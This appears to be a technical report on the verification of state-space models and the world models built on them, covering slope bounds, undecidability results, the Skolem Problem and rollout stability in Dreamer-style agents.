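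Another approach is to search for an invariant, a set that the update maps into itself. For example, the interval from 0.11 to 1 is invariant under x′ = tanh(2x + u) when the input u stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The lowest possible next state from this interval is tanh(0.22 − 0.1) ≈ 0.119, and tanh never exceeds 1, so a state that starts in the interval never leaves it.

This one calculation proves that the network can hold a bit indefinitely despite disturbances. A gain limit cannot show that, because two runs that start on opposite sides of zero never converge. Finding an invariant set is difficult in a network with hundreds of units, because the right set cannot be read directly from the weights.

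### Attention has no global limit

Attention takes the dot product of each item's query with the keys of the other items. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the items' values.

In the smallest example, each item is a single number that serves as query, key and value. The three items are ε, s and −s. At ε = 0, the output for the first item is 0 and its slope with respect to ε is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. A linear core has the same slope for every input, but here the slope grows without bound as s increases, so dot-product attention has no slope limit that holds for all inputs.

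Layer normalisation solves this by bounding the items. Suppose each item is a vector of 64 numbers, the model divides the dot products by √64 = 8, as is usual, and all weight matrices are the identity. Normalised vectors have a length of at most 8. If each vector moves by at most δ, the output changes by at most 8δ through the query, 8δ through the keys and δ through the values, or 17δ in total. This limit holds at every sequence length. In a trained model, the norms of the weight matrices multiply these terms. The normalisation before the attention also has a slope, which could reach 653 in Humphries and Midgley's models.

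The L2 gain of attention is less favourable because it can grow with sequence length. If every later item puts almost all its attention on the first item, a change of δ in the first item moves every later output by almost δ. After 10,000 steps, the L2 norm of the change in the output sequence is about 100δ, and it keeps growing as long as attention stays on the first item. A stable linear core has a single finite L2 gain bound that holds at every length, because the effect of old inputs decays. Attention can return to an old item at any time, which helps recall but makes such a bound harder to guarantee.

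Replacing the dot product with minus the squared distance between two items can also help, because distant items then get almost no weight. In the example with ε, s and −s, the slope then never exceeds about 1.65, however large s is. The limit still depends on the number of items, because many distant items can together outweigh a near one. With 10,000 copies of s and of −s, the slope can reach about 14.

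Bounding the output for a particular set of inputs is difficult for a different reason. Suppose two items both have the value 10, and the difference between their scores can vary from −0.1 to 0.1. Each weight then lies between 0.475 and 0.525. The output is exactly 10 because the weights add up to 1, but interval propagation treats the weights separately and returns a range from 9.5 to 10.5. To avoid this loss of precision, a verifier has to keep track of the sum of the weights, as in a Mamba cell. The problem recurs for every item in every layer of a transformer, and the bounds then pass through further dot products.

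### Mamba in a predictive controller

*Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* tried three networks as the predictor in a controller that carries out the first action of its best plan and then plans again. The first test system was a Van der Pol oscillator, which keeps oscillating unless a controller stops it. The controller had to make the oscillator follow a changing target, with 0.1 seconds for each decision.

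| Predictor | Parameters | Mean absolute tracking error | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 3,418 | 0.066 | 0.018 s |
| LSTM | 3,052 | 0.072 | 0.20 s |
| Transformer | 26,600 | 0.13 | 0.09 s |

The LSTM was almost as accurate but too slow. The transformer's poor result may come from numerical problems in training, so it isn't strong evidence against transformers. On a simulated system of four water tanks, Mamba had lower errors than the LSTM with fewer than a third of the parameters. Mamba also controlled a real laboratory device with two rotors, where each decision took an average of 0.038 seconds out of the 0.04 available.

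Noise partly reversed the ranking. Over 100 noisy runs on the oscillator, Mamba had the lower total error, but only because the LSTM started badly. The LSTM tracked the target more closely once its state had settled, probably because the Mamba controller resets its own state to zero before every decision and so depends entirely on the latest noisy measurement.

In another test, the Mamba controller also brought the oscillator to rest from all 100 starting states. This is good evidence of stability, but the paper leaves a proof to later work. A proof would need a bound on the prediction error, which an average error on test data does not provide.

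It would also need a limit on the predictor's slope. For a product of two bounded signals, the slope limit is the first signal's bound times the second's slope limit, plus the second signal's bound times the first's slope limit. Each decision uses predictions only 10 to 20 steps ahead, so the limit would not have to hold at every sequence length. But the paper does not compute a limit for any trained controller, and Humphries and Midgley's certificates for single Mamba blocks suggest such a limit could be far too large to be useful.

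## Which questions about a state-space model can be decided

When a certificate fails, either the bound is too loose or the model is unsafe, and the failure does not show which. An algorithm that always terminates with the right answer would avoid this ambiguity. Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* that no such algorithm exists for every SSM, even for the basic question of whether any input sequence makes the model accept.

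Satisfiability is the question of whether a state-space model accepts at least one input sequence. The model reads a sequence of items from a finite list and accepts it if the output after the last item is exactly 1. Many safety questions have this form. For example, in a world model with a finite set of actions, the output layers could produce 1 exactly when the predicted temperature is above a danger threshold. The model then predicts that no action sequence is dangerous if and only if it accepts none of them.

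### Counting with eigenvalue 1

The proof starts from counter machines, which have finitely many states and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step, the machine adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a positive counter, or tests whether a counter is zero, and then moves to a new state. Minsky proved that no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever reaches its final state.

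For each machine, Alsmann and Lange construct an SSM that accepts exactly those inputs that describe a complete run from the starting state to the final one. Each input item names an action and the state that follows it. The SSM doesn't have to run the machine, only to check a run that someone else has written down, and three layers are enough:

1. The first layer keeps the counters. For each one its core computes h′ = h + u, where u is 1 for an addition, −1 for a subtraction and 0 for a test.
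2. The second layer recalls the previous state. Its ReLU network then checks that the machine allows this step and that the counters have permitted values.
3. The third layer adds up the errors, again with h′ = h + u. The output network accepts if the total is zero and the last state is the final one.

For example, the actions "add 1, subtract 1, test for zero" produce the counter values 1, 0 and 0, so the test succeeds. Without the subtraction, the counter is 1 at the test and the second layer registers an error. A tiny network can test for zero, because relu(relu(x + 1) − 2·relu(x)) equals 1 at x = 0 and 0 at every other whole number.

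To recall the previous state, the second layer stores each bit of the state's description with the recurrence h′ = h/4 + x. If the current bit is 0, h is at most 1/12 when the previous bit was 0 and at least 1/4 when it was 1. If the current bit is 1, h is between 1 and 13/12 when the previous bit was 0 and between 5/4 and 4/3 when it was 1. A ReLU network can tell the four cases apart because there are gaps between these ranges.

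All three cores are diagonal and time-invariant, and their only eigenvalues are 0, 1/4 and 1. Knowing all of a model's eigenvalues therefore doesn't provide a general way to decide whether the model accepts at least one input. The limited computational power of these cores doesn't make the question decidable either. Merrill and colleagues showed that S4 can solve only problems in the small class TC⁰. A single run is therefore easy to check, but deciding whether the model accepts any input at all means searching through runs of unlimited length.

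The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all models, but a particular trained model may still be easy to verify. A verifier can also try all inputs in order of length, which finds an accepted input if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, so this method cannot confirm that a model is safe.

The problem remains undecidable even when the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length, because a counter can never exceed that length. With a fixed number format, the counters eventually fail. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 no longer changes a counter once it reaches 16,777,216.

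### Limits on length and precision

Alsmann and Lange show that the problem becomes decidable if one limits either the input length or the number of bits per number. The table gives the complexity classes. When a limit is part of the question, the class depends on whether one measures complexity against the limit itself or against the number of digits needed to write it. For example, a limit of 1,000,000 items has seven digits.

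| Restriction | Time-invariant core | Selective diagonal core |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Length limit, cost measured against the limit | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit, cost measured against its digits | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Bit limit, cost measured against the limit | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
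| Bit limit, cost measured against its digits | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here the solution is an unsafe input, and running the model on it confirms that it is unsafe. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, possibly in exponential time. NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are defined like NP and PSPACE, but with exponential limits on time and memory instead of polynomial ones.

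The bounded-length problem is NP-hard even for a single layer. Suppose the task is to choose numbers from the list 3, 5, 8 that add up to 11, using each at most once. Each input item names one of the numbers, a core with eigenvalue 1 adds them up, and further entries of the state count how often each number occurs. The output network accepts if the sum is 11 and no count exceeds 1, so it accepts the input 3, 8. With long lists of large numbers, this is a standard NP-complete problem, and Alsmann and Lange use a version with vectors. A verifier's search may therefore be slow even when the input is short and the core only keeps a running sum. Alsmann and Lange suggest using SMT solvers, which search for solutions to logical and arithmetic constraints, or accepting methods that sometimes give no answer.

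With fixed-width numbers, a model has only finitely many states. If L layers each store d numbers of b bits, there are at most 2^(Ldb) states. When a long accepted input brings the model to the same state twice, the model still accepts the input with the part in between removed. Alsmann and Lange conclude that if the model accepts anything, it accepts an input of at most 2^(2Ldb) items. For six layers that each store 64 numbers of 16 bits, this limit is about 10³⁶⁹⁹. A search needs to store only the current state and a step counter, which is why the problem is in PSPACE, but the search could take too long to be practical.

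The PSPACE-hardness proof needs only six bits per number. It translates formulas of temporal logic, such as "the alarm stays on until someone resets it", into SSMs. An SSM's state depends only on the inputs so far, so the proof feeds in the events in reverse order. The cell that tracks this formula becomes 1 if a reset occurs at the current step, keeps its value if the alarm is on, and becomes 0 otherwise. Keeping the value at some steps and erasing it at others requires a coefficient that depends on the input, so the proof covers only selective cores. It is an open question whether time-invariant cores are easier to verify with fixed-width numbers.

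None of the upper limits in the table depends on linearity, and at this level of generality a linear core gives a verifier no known advantage. Alsmann and Lange's proof that the bounded-length problem is in NP uses only the fact that the model runs in polynomial time, which is also true of an LSTM or a transformer. The argument about repeated states applies to any recurrent network with a fixed number of bits. It doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because their cache grows with the input. But Sälzer and colleagues studied satisfiability for transformer encoders in 2024, and Alsmann and Lange describe those complexity results as similar to their own.

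### One recurrence without inputs

The counter machine needs inputs and nonlinear layers. Without them, the model reduces to x(k+1) = Ax(k) with one output, y(k) = Cx(k). The outputs form a linear recurrence sequence whose order, the number of earlier terms that determine the next, is at most the number of state variables. The Skolem Problem is to decide whether such a sequence contains a zero, and it is still not known whether any algorithm can do this. Bacik and colleagues quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who finds the lack of an answer "faintly outrageous". *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) gives an equivalent problem, deciding whether a simple program loop with linear updates ever stops.

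By the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, the zeros consist of finitely many regular patterns, such as every third step, and finitely many isolated steps. An algorithm can find the patterns, but no known proof of the theorem shows how far to search for the isolated zeros.

The difficulty comes from the dominant eigenvalues, which share the largest absolute value. Suppose they are a complex pair of absolute value 0.99, and all the other eigenvalues are distinct and at most 0.9 in absolute value. The output at step k, divided by 0.99ᵏ, is a cosine wave plus a remainder that shrinks by about 9% per step. The output can be zero only when the wave is as small as the remainder. Baker's theorem, a result from number theory, limits how close to zero the wave can come at step k without being exactly zero. This limit shrinks much more slowly than the remainder, so after a computable step the output can no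 longer be zero. With more dominant eigenvalues, several waves can almost cancel one another, and mathematicians have no computable limit that works in general.

According to *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2026), the problem is decidable at any order if there are at most three dominant eigenvalues. This should cover most trained diagonal cores, even those with 64 or more states, because their dominant eigenvalues are usually a single real number or one complex pair. An S4D core can fall outside this class at the start of training, because its eigenvalues can all have the same absolute value.

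Without a condition on the eigenvalues, algorithms for the Skolem Problem are known only up to order 4. Bacik (2025), in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences*, settled the last order-4 case, which involves complex numbers. Hagihara (2026), in *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions*, still described the general problem as open in November 2026. The AI-generated mathematics of that autumn does not seem to have changed this. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection of such results from October in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and logic, lists nothing on the Skolem Problem.

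Luca and colleagues have partial results for the general case. They construct a set that contains almost all step numbers, in the sense of density, and show that an algorithm can decide whether any given sequence has a zero at a step in the set. They also show that a strengthened version of Cramér's conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers would settle the whole problem by ruling out isolated zeros beyond step exp(exp(10H log H)), where H is the largest absolute value among the order, the integer coefficients and the starting values. For H = 12 this step number has more than 10¹²⁹ digits, so searching up to it would be impractical for a verifier.

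Remainders sometimes give a much shorter proof. The numbers 1 + 2ⁿ leave the remainders 2, 3, 5, 2, 3, 5, … when divided by 7. Because this pattern repeats, checking three terms proves that none of the numbers is 0. Skolem conjectured that a proof of this kind exists for every sequence that has no repeated eigenvalues and no zeros, including when it is continued backwards. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* explains that if this conjecture and another from number theory are true, an algorithm can decide the problem for all sequences without repeated eigenvalues. The conjectures are needed only to guarantee that the algorithm always stops, and any answer it gives is correct even if they are false.

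The Positivity Problem is to decide whether every term of a linear recurrence sequence is non-negative. It matters more to a verifier than the Skolem Problem and is at least as hard, because if the terms vₙ of a linear recurrence sequence are integers, then vₙ² − 1 is also a linear recurrence sequence, and its terms are all non-negative exactly when no vₙ is zero. Bacik and colleagues report that Positivity is decidable up to order 5. An algorithm for order 6 would require substantial new results on how closely fractions can approximate certain numbers.

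More can be decided when A is diagonalisable, as in S4D and the LRU. The output is then a sum of constant multiples of λ₁ᵏ, λ₂ᵏ and so on, without the powers of k that repeated eigenvalues can otherwise produce. Positivity is decidable for these sequences up to order 9. Bacik and colleagues give a sequence of order 10 for which they cannot decide it.

An algorithm can decide whether all terms are non-negative from some step on, for diagonalisable matrices of any size. *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) credits this result to Ouaknine and Worrell. Nobody knows how to make the algorithm also find that step in every case. If it did, a verifier could check the earlier terms one by one and solve Positivity as well. For a large diagonal core without inputs, a verifier can therefore always decide whether a prediction is eventually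 safe, but has no known general method for deciding whether it is safe throughout.

### From an unlimited horizon to a finite window

Much of this difficulty comes from exact thresholds. If the core is contractive and the property has a margin, a finite check can decide the property over an unlimited horizon, even with inputs and nonlinear output layers. The argument below is original to this report, not taken from these papers, but it is short enough to check by hand.

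Suppose the model starts from the zero state, and the distance between two runs with the same inputs shrinks at every step to at most r times its previous value, where r < 1. Let D be the largest distance between two states the model can reach, and suppose that states a distance g apart give outputs that differ by at most Kg. If we replace the state m steps before the end of a run with zero and apply the last m inputs again, the final output changes by at most KDrᵐ, so the earlier inputs can affect it by at most that amount.

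If KD = 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, the window must satisfy rᵐ ≤ 0.01, which means that m is at least log(0.01)/log(r):

| Factor r per step | Window |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 steps |
| 0.99 | 459 steps |
| 0.999 | 4,603 steps |

Suppose the output must always stay below 0.5, and r = 0.9. The verifier finds the highest output that any input of at most 44 items can produce from the zero state. If that output is below 0.49, no input of any length can reach 0.5. If it is 0.5 or more, the input that produces it is a real counterexample. If it falls in between, the verifier has to consider longer inputs. Allowing about 22 more items makes the 0.01 tolerance ten times smaller. At r = 0.99, the same reduction takes about 229 more. The procedure eventually gives an answer unless the outputs come arbitrarily close to 0.5 without ever reaching it.

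In a stack of layers, the effect of an old state may grow before it fades, so the bound becomes C·rᵐ for some constant C. The window grows only with the logarithm of C. With C = 1,000 and r = 0.99, it is 1,146 steps instead of 459. In a rollout, r has to be the rate for the whole loop, including the predictions that the model feeds back to itself.

The remaining problem, Alsmann and Lange's bounded-length problem, is decidable but NP-complete. With four possible actions at each step, there are about 10²⁷⁶ sequences of 459 steps, so a verifier cannot try them all. If the core is time-invariant and its output is a weighted sum of the state's entries, the verifier can compute the range of a linear classifier's score with the exact formula instead of searching. If the model has nonlinear layers, the verifier needs either a solver or a bound, which may be loose.

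Without a margin, the problem can be undecidable even for a contracting core that forgets quickly. The Post correspondence problem shows why. Given a list of word pairs, such as (a, baa), (ab, aa) and (bba, bb), the task is to decide whether some sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, produces the same string when the first words are joined as when the second words are joined. In this example, taking the third, second, third and first pairs works, since both sides spell bbaabbbaa. No algorithm can solve this problem for every list.

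A selective core with two cells can store the two strings as base-4 fractions, with the digit 1 for a and 2 for b. When a new pair arrives, each cell shifts its old digits to the right and puts the new word in front, so the input lists the pairs in reverse order. Shifting by one place divides the state by 4, so old inputs fade by at least that factor at every step. A ReLU network can output 1 minus the absolute difference between the cells, which is exactly 1 only if the strings are equal. Whether the model ever accepts is therefore undecidable, even though r = 1/4. If two strings first differ at the 50th letter, the output is only about 4⁻⁵⁰ below 1. A verifier with a margin of 0.01 would treat them as equal, and a window of a few steps would then be enough.

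The finite-window argument fails for a core with eigenvalue 1, because rᵐ is 1 for every m. In the counter construction, one addition at the first step changes the counter forever, and a test for zero a million steps later can depend on it. A finite window therefore requires a linear core without permanent memory.

The argument also fails for Mamba without a floor on the timescale, because no single r below 1 then holds for every input. A floor restores a finite window for each cell. For a tolerance of 1%, the window is 5,050 steps in Humphries and Midgley's bounded model. The tiny floor they certified for the softplus model gives more than 10²¹ steps, too many to be useful. A window for several Mamba layers also has to allow for gaps in the output of one layer, because these gaps change the next layer's timescales.

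## World models with state-space cores: from S4WM to Drama

A finite check works only if the whole rollout contracts, but in existing world models with linear cores, the core is only one part of the loop. Most of these models are modified versions of Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019.

### The Dreamer design

A Dreamer agent learns a world model from recorded experience and uses it to train a policy, the network that chooses actions. An encoder compresses each observation, usually an image, into a short code, the latent. In DreamerV3, the 2023 version, the latent has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. At every step, a recurrent core takes in the latent and the action and updates its state. A small network uses this state to compute probabilities for the next latent, and the program draws one at random. Other small networks,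 the prediction heads, estimate the image, the reward and whether the episode continues.

While the agent acts in the real environment, the encoder supplies the latents. A rollout, which this literature calls imagination, has no observations after the first step, so the model continues from latents it has sampled itself. The policy and a second network that estimates future reward train entirely on these rollouts, as *ARROW* (2026) explains for an agent of this type. Rollouts are typically about 15 steps long. If the model is wrong, the policy learns the wrong behavior, and *Drama* (Wang, Dusparic and colleagues, 2024) describes detecting such errors as "difficult, if not impossible".

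The names are confusing here. Hafner and colleagues call their core a recurrent state-space model, and the survey *World Models* (2026) describes Dreamer as a latent state-space model, but the core is not linear. It is a gated recurrent unit (GRU). *ADE* (2026) writes one step as

h′ = GRU(h, ψ(W[z; a] + b))

where h is the state, z the latent, a the action and ψ a nonlinear function. Unlike a stable linear core, a GRU can have several resting states for the same constant input, because its gates depend on its state.

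### S4WM and Recall to Imagine

In *Facing Off World Model Backbones*, Deng, Park and Ahn (2023) introduced S4WM, the first world model built around S4. They also had to change the encoder. DreamerV3's encoder reads the core's state as well as the observation, so it has to process a recorded sequence one step at a time. S4WM's encoder reads only the observation, so it can encode a whole sequence at once, and the core can then process that sequence in parallel.

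This change matters as much for verification as the linear core does. When the observations and actions are recorded, signals pass only from the encoder through the layers to the heads. So if the cores are stable, two runs that start from different states converge, as they do in any stack of stable S4 or LRU layers. In DreamerV3, the encoder creates a feedback loop even on recorded data.

Deng and colleagues compared S4WM with a GRU core and a transformer core. A scripted agent walked through every room of a 3D maze and then visited the rooms again. The models saw the images from the first tour and had to predict those from the second, given only the actions. The last three columns of the table give the mean squared error of the predicted images.

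| Maze | Steps seen | Steps predicted | GRU | Transformer | S4WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 301 | 200 | 62.2 | 62.9 | 27.3 |
| Four rooms | 501 | 500 | 219.4 | 224.4 | 44.0 |
| Ten rooms | 1,101 | 900 | 323.1 | 360.4 | 224.4 |

All three models could reconstruct images they had just seen, with errors below 3, so the differences come from memory and prediction. The GRU and the transformer made large errors within 50 steps, while S4WM stayed fairly accurate for up to 500. In a simpler 2D world, where the agent collects keys and uses them up opening doors, S4WM's error with seven keys was 0.10, compared with 6.28 for the GRU and 9.24 for the transformer. The transformer was best at one task, recalling what happened after a sudden jump to an earlier point in a short history.

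S4WM fed its own latents back for 500 steps, evidently without ruining its predictions on these paths. But the environments were deterministic, and the actions came from the same script as in training. A policy optimized for high predicted rewards may take the model to states that no script reaches.

Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) added the policy in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*. Their agent, Recall to Imagine (R2I), is DreamerV3 with a diagonal state-space core and an encoder that reads only the observation. The change to the encoder did not reduce the agent's scores. They also tried S4's diagonal-plus-rank-one matrix, but it made rollouts two to three times slower and did not improve the agent.

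In Memory Maze, an agent must repeatedly find objects in a maze it has explored. After up to 400 million steps, R2I scored 33.6, 52.0 and 58.1 on the three smaller sizes, which is 127%, 117% and 105% of the human score. On the largest maze it reached 60% of the human score. Dreamer did about as well as R2I on the smallest maze and clearly worse on the others. R2I ran up to nine times as fast as DreamerV3. The two performed about equally on standard games and control tasks.

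The spectrum allows this memory but does not guarantee it. When R2I was trained on sequences of 64 steps, it failed completely on recall tasks longer than that, but training on sequences of 256 steps solved the problem. A stable core doesn't guarantee stable training either. Samsami and colleagues cite earlier tests in which an agent with an S4D core and no world model came last among 13 and often produced invalid numbers, probably because its gradients exploded.

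In November 2026, *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still used R2I as its state-space example, testing it alongside DreamerV3 and a transformer model. However, R2I scores low after few interactions. *Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.74 for R2I on the 13 × 13 maze after 3 million interactions and 2.90 for DreamerV3 after 1 million.

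Their own agent, also based on DreamerV3, reached 30.37 after 1 million. It keeps an explicit list of landmark positions and computes how each landmark's direction changes as the agent moves. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agent's perception networks had extra training with labels from the simulator. When Li and colleagues gave R2I a similar memory, though without one correction to the estimated heading, it reached 9.36 after 3 million. Each entry in the list is a direction, a distance or an age that a person can check, which is an advantage for verification that no linear core provides.

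### S5WM, Drama and GLAM

In *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models*, Krinner, Aljalbout and colleagues (2025) set out to speed up training for racing drones. Their S5WM replaces the GRU in DreamerV3 with S5, a diagonal variant of S4. World-model training was up to 10 times faster and overall training up to 4 times faster, with rewards similar to those of existing methods. They also flew the resulting policies on real quadrotors.

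Drama uses Mamba-2, in which every entry in a head's state decays by the same input-dependent factor. Wang and colleagues tested it on Atari100k, a set of 26 video games with only 100,000 steps of experience in each. A score of 0% means random play, and 100% means the level of a human player.

| Agent | Core | Parameters | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | Mamba-2 | 7 million | 105% | 27% |
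| DreamerV3, small | GRU | 12 million | 37% | 7% |
| DreamerV3 | GRU | 200 million | 125% | 49% |
| STORM | Transformer | Not reported | 127% | 58% |

Drama's core is only part of the reason it performs impressively for its size. Wang and colleagues also introduced a way of starting rollouts from situations the model has already learned well. When they replaced this with uniform sampling, the mean score fell to 80%. A separate test in a small grid world compared the cores more directly. On sequences of 1,664 items, the prediction error was about 14% for both versions of Mamba and 35% for a GRU, though the GRU's error varied widely between runs. A transformer ran out of memory.

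*GLAM* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) runs two Mamba modules in parallel. One reads the changes between successive steps over the last 16 items, and the other reads the last 4 items and predicts the next change. He, Liang and colleagues report better Atari100k scores than earlier methods. The short windows make forgetting easy to prove if both modules start from an empty state for every prediction, because two runs with the same last 16 latents and actions then give the same prediction, whatever the eigenvalues are.

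None of this work set out to make world models easier to verify. Deng, Samsami, Wang and their colleagues do not prove any stability results or verify any properties of their models. Krinner, He and their colleagues list faster training and better predictions as their contributions.

### Video world models

Video world models generate the next frames in response to a user's actions, and many have a short memory. *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (2025) gives the example of a simulated game whose surroundings may change entirely when the player looks right and then left again. To fix this, it combines state-space layers, which carry the long-term memory, with attention over nearby frames, so the time needed for each frame stays constant. *StateSpaceDiffuser* (2025) instead runs Mamba over the whole history and passes the result to a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing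 noise step by step.

*StrideWorld* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video models, cites SANA-WM, a "hybrid linear diffusion transformer" for minute-scale videos. Video models that generate frames one after another use their earlier output as input, so small errors accumulate. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) calls this compounding errors and describes long rollouts as a long-standing bottleneck.

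### One imagined step

The Memory Maze version of R2I has five layers, each with a core of 512 state entries. These are the operations in one step of a rollout:

| Operation | Linear | Random |
|---|---|---|
| The policy network reads the latent and the state, and the program draws an action | No | Yes |
| The first core updates its state from the old state, the latent and the action | Yes | No |
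| A smooth nonlinearity, a gated layer and a normalisation process the output | No | No |
| Four more cores follow, each with the same three operations after it | Only the cores | No |
| A network turns the last output into probabilities for the next latent | No | No |
| The program draws the 32 values of the next latent | No | Yes |

The new latent enters the first core at the next step, so that core's input depends on the states of all five cores, through every nonlinear and random operation in the table. The reward and image heads do not affect the next state.

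The feedback loop differs in the other models. S4WM follows a given list of actions, so its loop runs only through the latents. S5WM also feeds back its prediction of whether the episode continues, because a predicted end erases the core's state. Drama computes the decay factors from the latent and action, so feedback changes the core's coefficients as well as its input. Wang and colleagues rely on these factors to clear the memory between episodes. A long timescale erases most of the state, but training isn't guaranteed to produce one, whereas the explicit resets in R2I and S5WM always work if their trigger signal is correct.

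Krinner and colleagues point out that a computer cannot run the steps of a rollout in parallel, because each action depends on the state before it. The exact formulas for linear cores fail in a rollout for the same reason, since they add up the effects of inputs that must be known in advance.

### A stable core in a chaotic loop

A one-number example shows how much the feedback can change. The core

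x′ = 0.5x + 0.5u

has eigenvalue 0.5, so it forgets half of its state at every step. Suppose the rest of the model computes the next input from the state as u = g(x) = 6.8x(1 − x). Then

x′ = 0.5x + 3.4x(1 − x) = 3.9x − 3.4x²

Substituting y = (3.4/3.9)x gives y′ = 3.9y(1 − y), the logistic map with parameter 3.9, which is a standard example of chaos. This map has a cycle of length three, so by a theorem of Li and Yorke there are uncountably many starting points such that the trajectories from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again.

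Suppose two runs start at 0.3 and 0.300001. If both receive the inputs recorded from the first run, the gap between them shrinks to about a billionth in ten steps. If each run computes its own inputs, the gap grows to about 0.0001, and after roughly 30 steps the runs are usually unrelated.

The same core behaves quite differently when only the strength of the feedback changes. The table describes typical runs that start between 0 and 1.

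| Feedback g(x) | Core eigenvalue | Logistic parameter | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x(1 − x) | 0.5 | 2 | Settles at one value |
| 5.4x(1 − x) | 0.5 | 3.2 | Alternates between two values |
| 6.8x(1 − x) | 0.5 | 3.9 | Chaotic |

The core's spectrum therefore does not determine how a rollout behaves. The core has a gain of 1, so the small-gain theorem would guarantee that runs converge if the slope of g stayed below 1 in absolute value. In the chaotic case, the slope is 6.8 at x = 0.

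### What still holds in a rollout

The state stays bounded if the inputs that the model feeds back are bounded. In the example, the next state is the average of the old state and the input, so bounded inputs keep it bounded, as in a Mamba cell. But the function g is unbounded. A run that starts between 0 and 1.14 stays there, but one that starts at 1.2 soon becomes negative and then falls without limit. Clipping g to the range from −1.7 to 1.7 would prevent this without affecting the chaotic runs.

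Dreamer's latents are bounded because each of the 32 variables takes one of 32 values. Discrete actions are also bounded, and normalisation limits the input to each later layer. If the cores are stable, a verifier can therefore compute a bound on every core's state that holds for any policy and any rollout length. S5WM draws continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution, which is unbounded, so the program has to clip them for this bound to hold. The GRU's state is bounded too.

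The linear formulas also remain exact for a fixed sequence of core inputs. After a rollout, a verifier can use the recorded latents and actions to calculate how much each one contributed to the first core's state. In a time-invariant core, the same formula shows how much of its state the core retains during a rollout. R2I starts training with timescales between 0.001 and 0.1. At these timescales, a non-oscillating mode with a real part of −½, a usual starting value, retains between 47% and 99% of its content over 15 steps.

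A verifier cannot check all possible sequences one by one, because a single latent has 32³², or about 10⁴⁸, possible values. For the first core, it may not need to. R2I gives every value of every latent variable a probability of at least 1 in 3,200, so a rollout can in principle follow any sequence of latents, and the feedback changes only how likely each sequence is. If the latents and actions enter the first core linearly, a verifier can therefore find the worst choice at each step separately and add up the effects, as with the synonyms in a linear classifier.

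The resulting range is valid, but it will rarely be narrow enough to prove anything useful, because it includes sequences in which walls and objects appear and vanish at random. A useful guarantee for such a model would have to bound the probability of a bad outcome, and that probability depends on the whole loop.

For smooth feedback, a verifier can also calculate how a small gap changes from one step to the next. If the core is x′ = Ax + Bu and the rest of the model computes u = φ(x), the Jacobian (the matrix of slopes) of the rollout is

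J = A + B·φ′(x)

The first term is the core and the second is the feedback. In the chaotic example their sum is 0.5 + 3.4(1 − 2x) = 3.9 − 6.8x, which is 1.86 at x = 0.3 and −2.9 at x = 1. Even if A is diagonal, the feedback term usually mixes the entries of the state and changes at every step, so the eigenvalues of the Jacobians at individual steps do not determine the growth over many steps. A selective core adds a third term, because a change in the state also changes the later decay factors.

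These Jacobians also matter during training. Krinner and colleagues improve the policy by passing gradients backwards through the rollout, which multiplies together the Jacobians of its steps. In the chaotic example, the product typically grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step, or roughly a thousandfold over 15 steps.

Discrete latents can make the Jacobian misleading. A small change in the state usually leaves a sampled value unchanged, so the feedback term is zero, but occasionally the value jumps. For example, suppose a loop updates x to 0.5x + 0.5 when x is at least 0 and to 0.5x − 0.5 when x is negative. Its slope is 0.5 everywhere except at 0, yet it has two stable resting states, 1 and −1. Runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end up 2 apart. A verifier who looked only at the slopes along each run would wrongly conclude that the starting state has no lasting effect.

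### Environments that do not forget

If a designer forced the whole loop to contract, the model could not retain information indefinitely, even though many environments have state that persists. For example, a door stays unlocked after the agent unlocks it, but a contracting model's predictions eventually stop depending on whether the agent unlocked it.

Chaotic environments are harder still. The best-known is the Lorenz system, three differential equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a model of atmospheric convection. With the usual constants, a small gap between two runs grows by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time, so two states that start a millionth apart are typically about 0.009 apart after 10 units. A contracting model that starts from the same two states keeps its predictions within a millionth of each other, so at least one of them must be wrong by about half the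 true gap. After 20 units, the true gap is about as large as the system's swings. An accurate step-by-step model therefore has to let small gaps grow.

Hu, Ahmadi Daryakenari and colleagues (2024), in *State-space models are accurate and efficient neural operators for dynamical systems*, trained Mamba on the Lorenz system, with and without an external force, and on several other systems. They compared it with 11 alternatives, including GRUs, LSTMs and transformers. Mamba ranked in the top three in all but one test and used about as much compute as the small recurrent networks.

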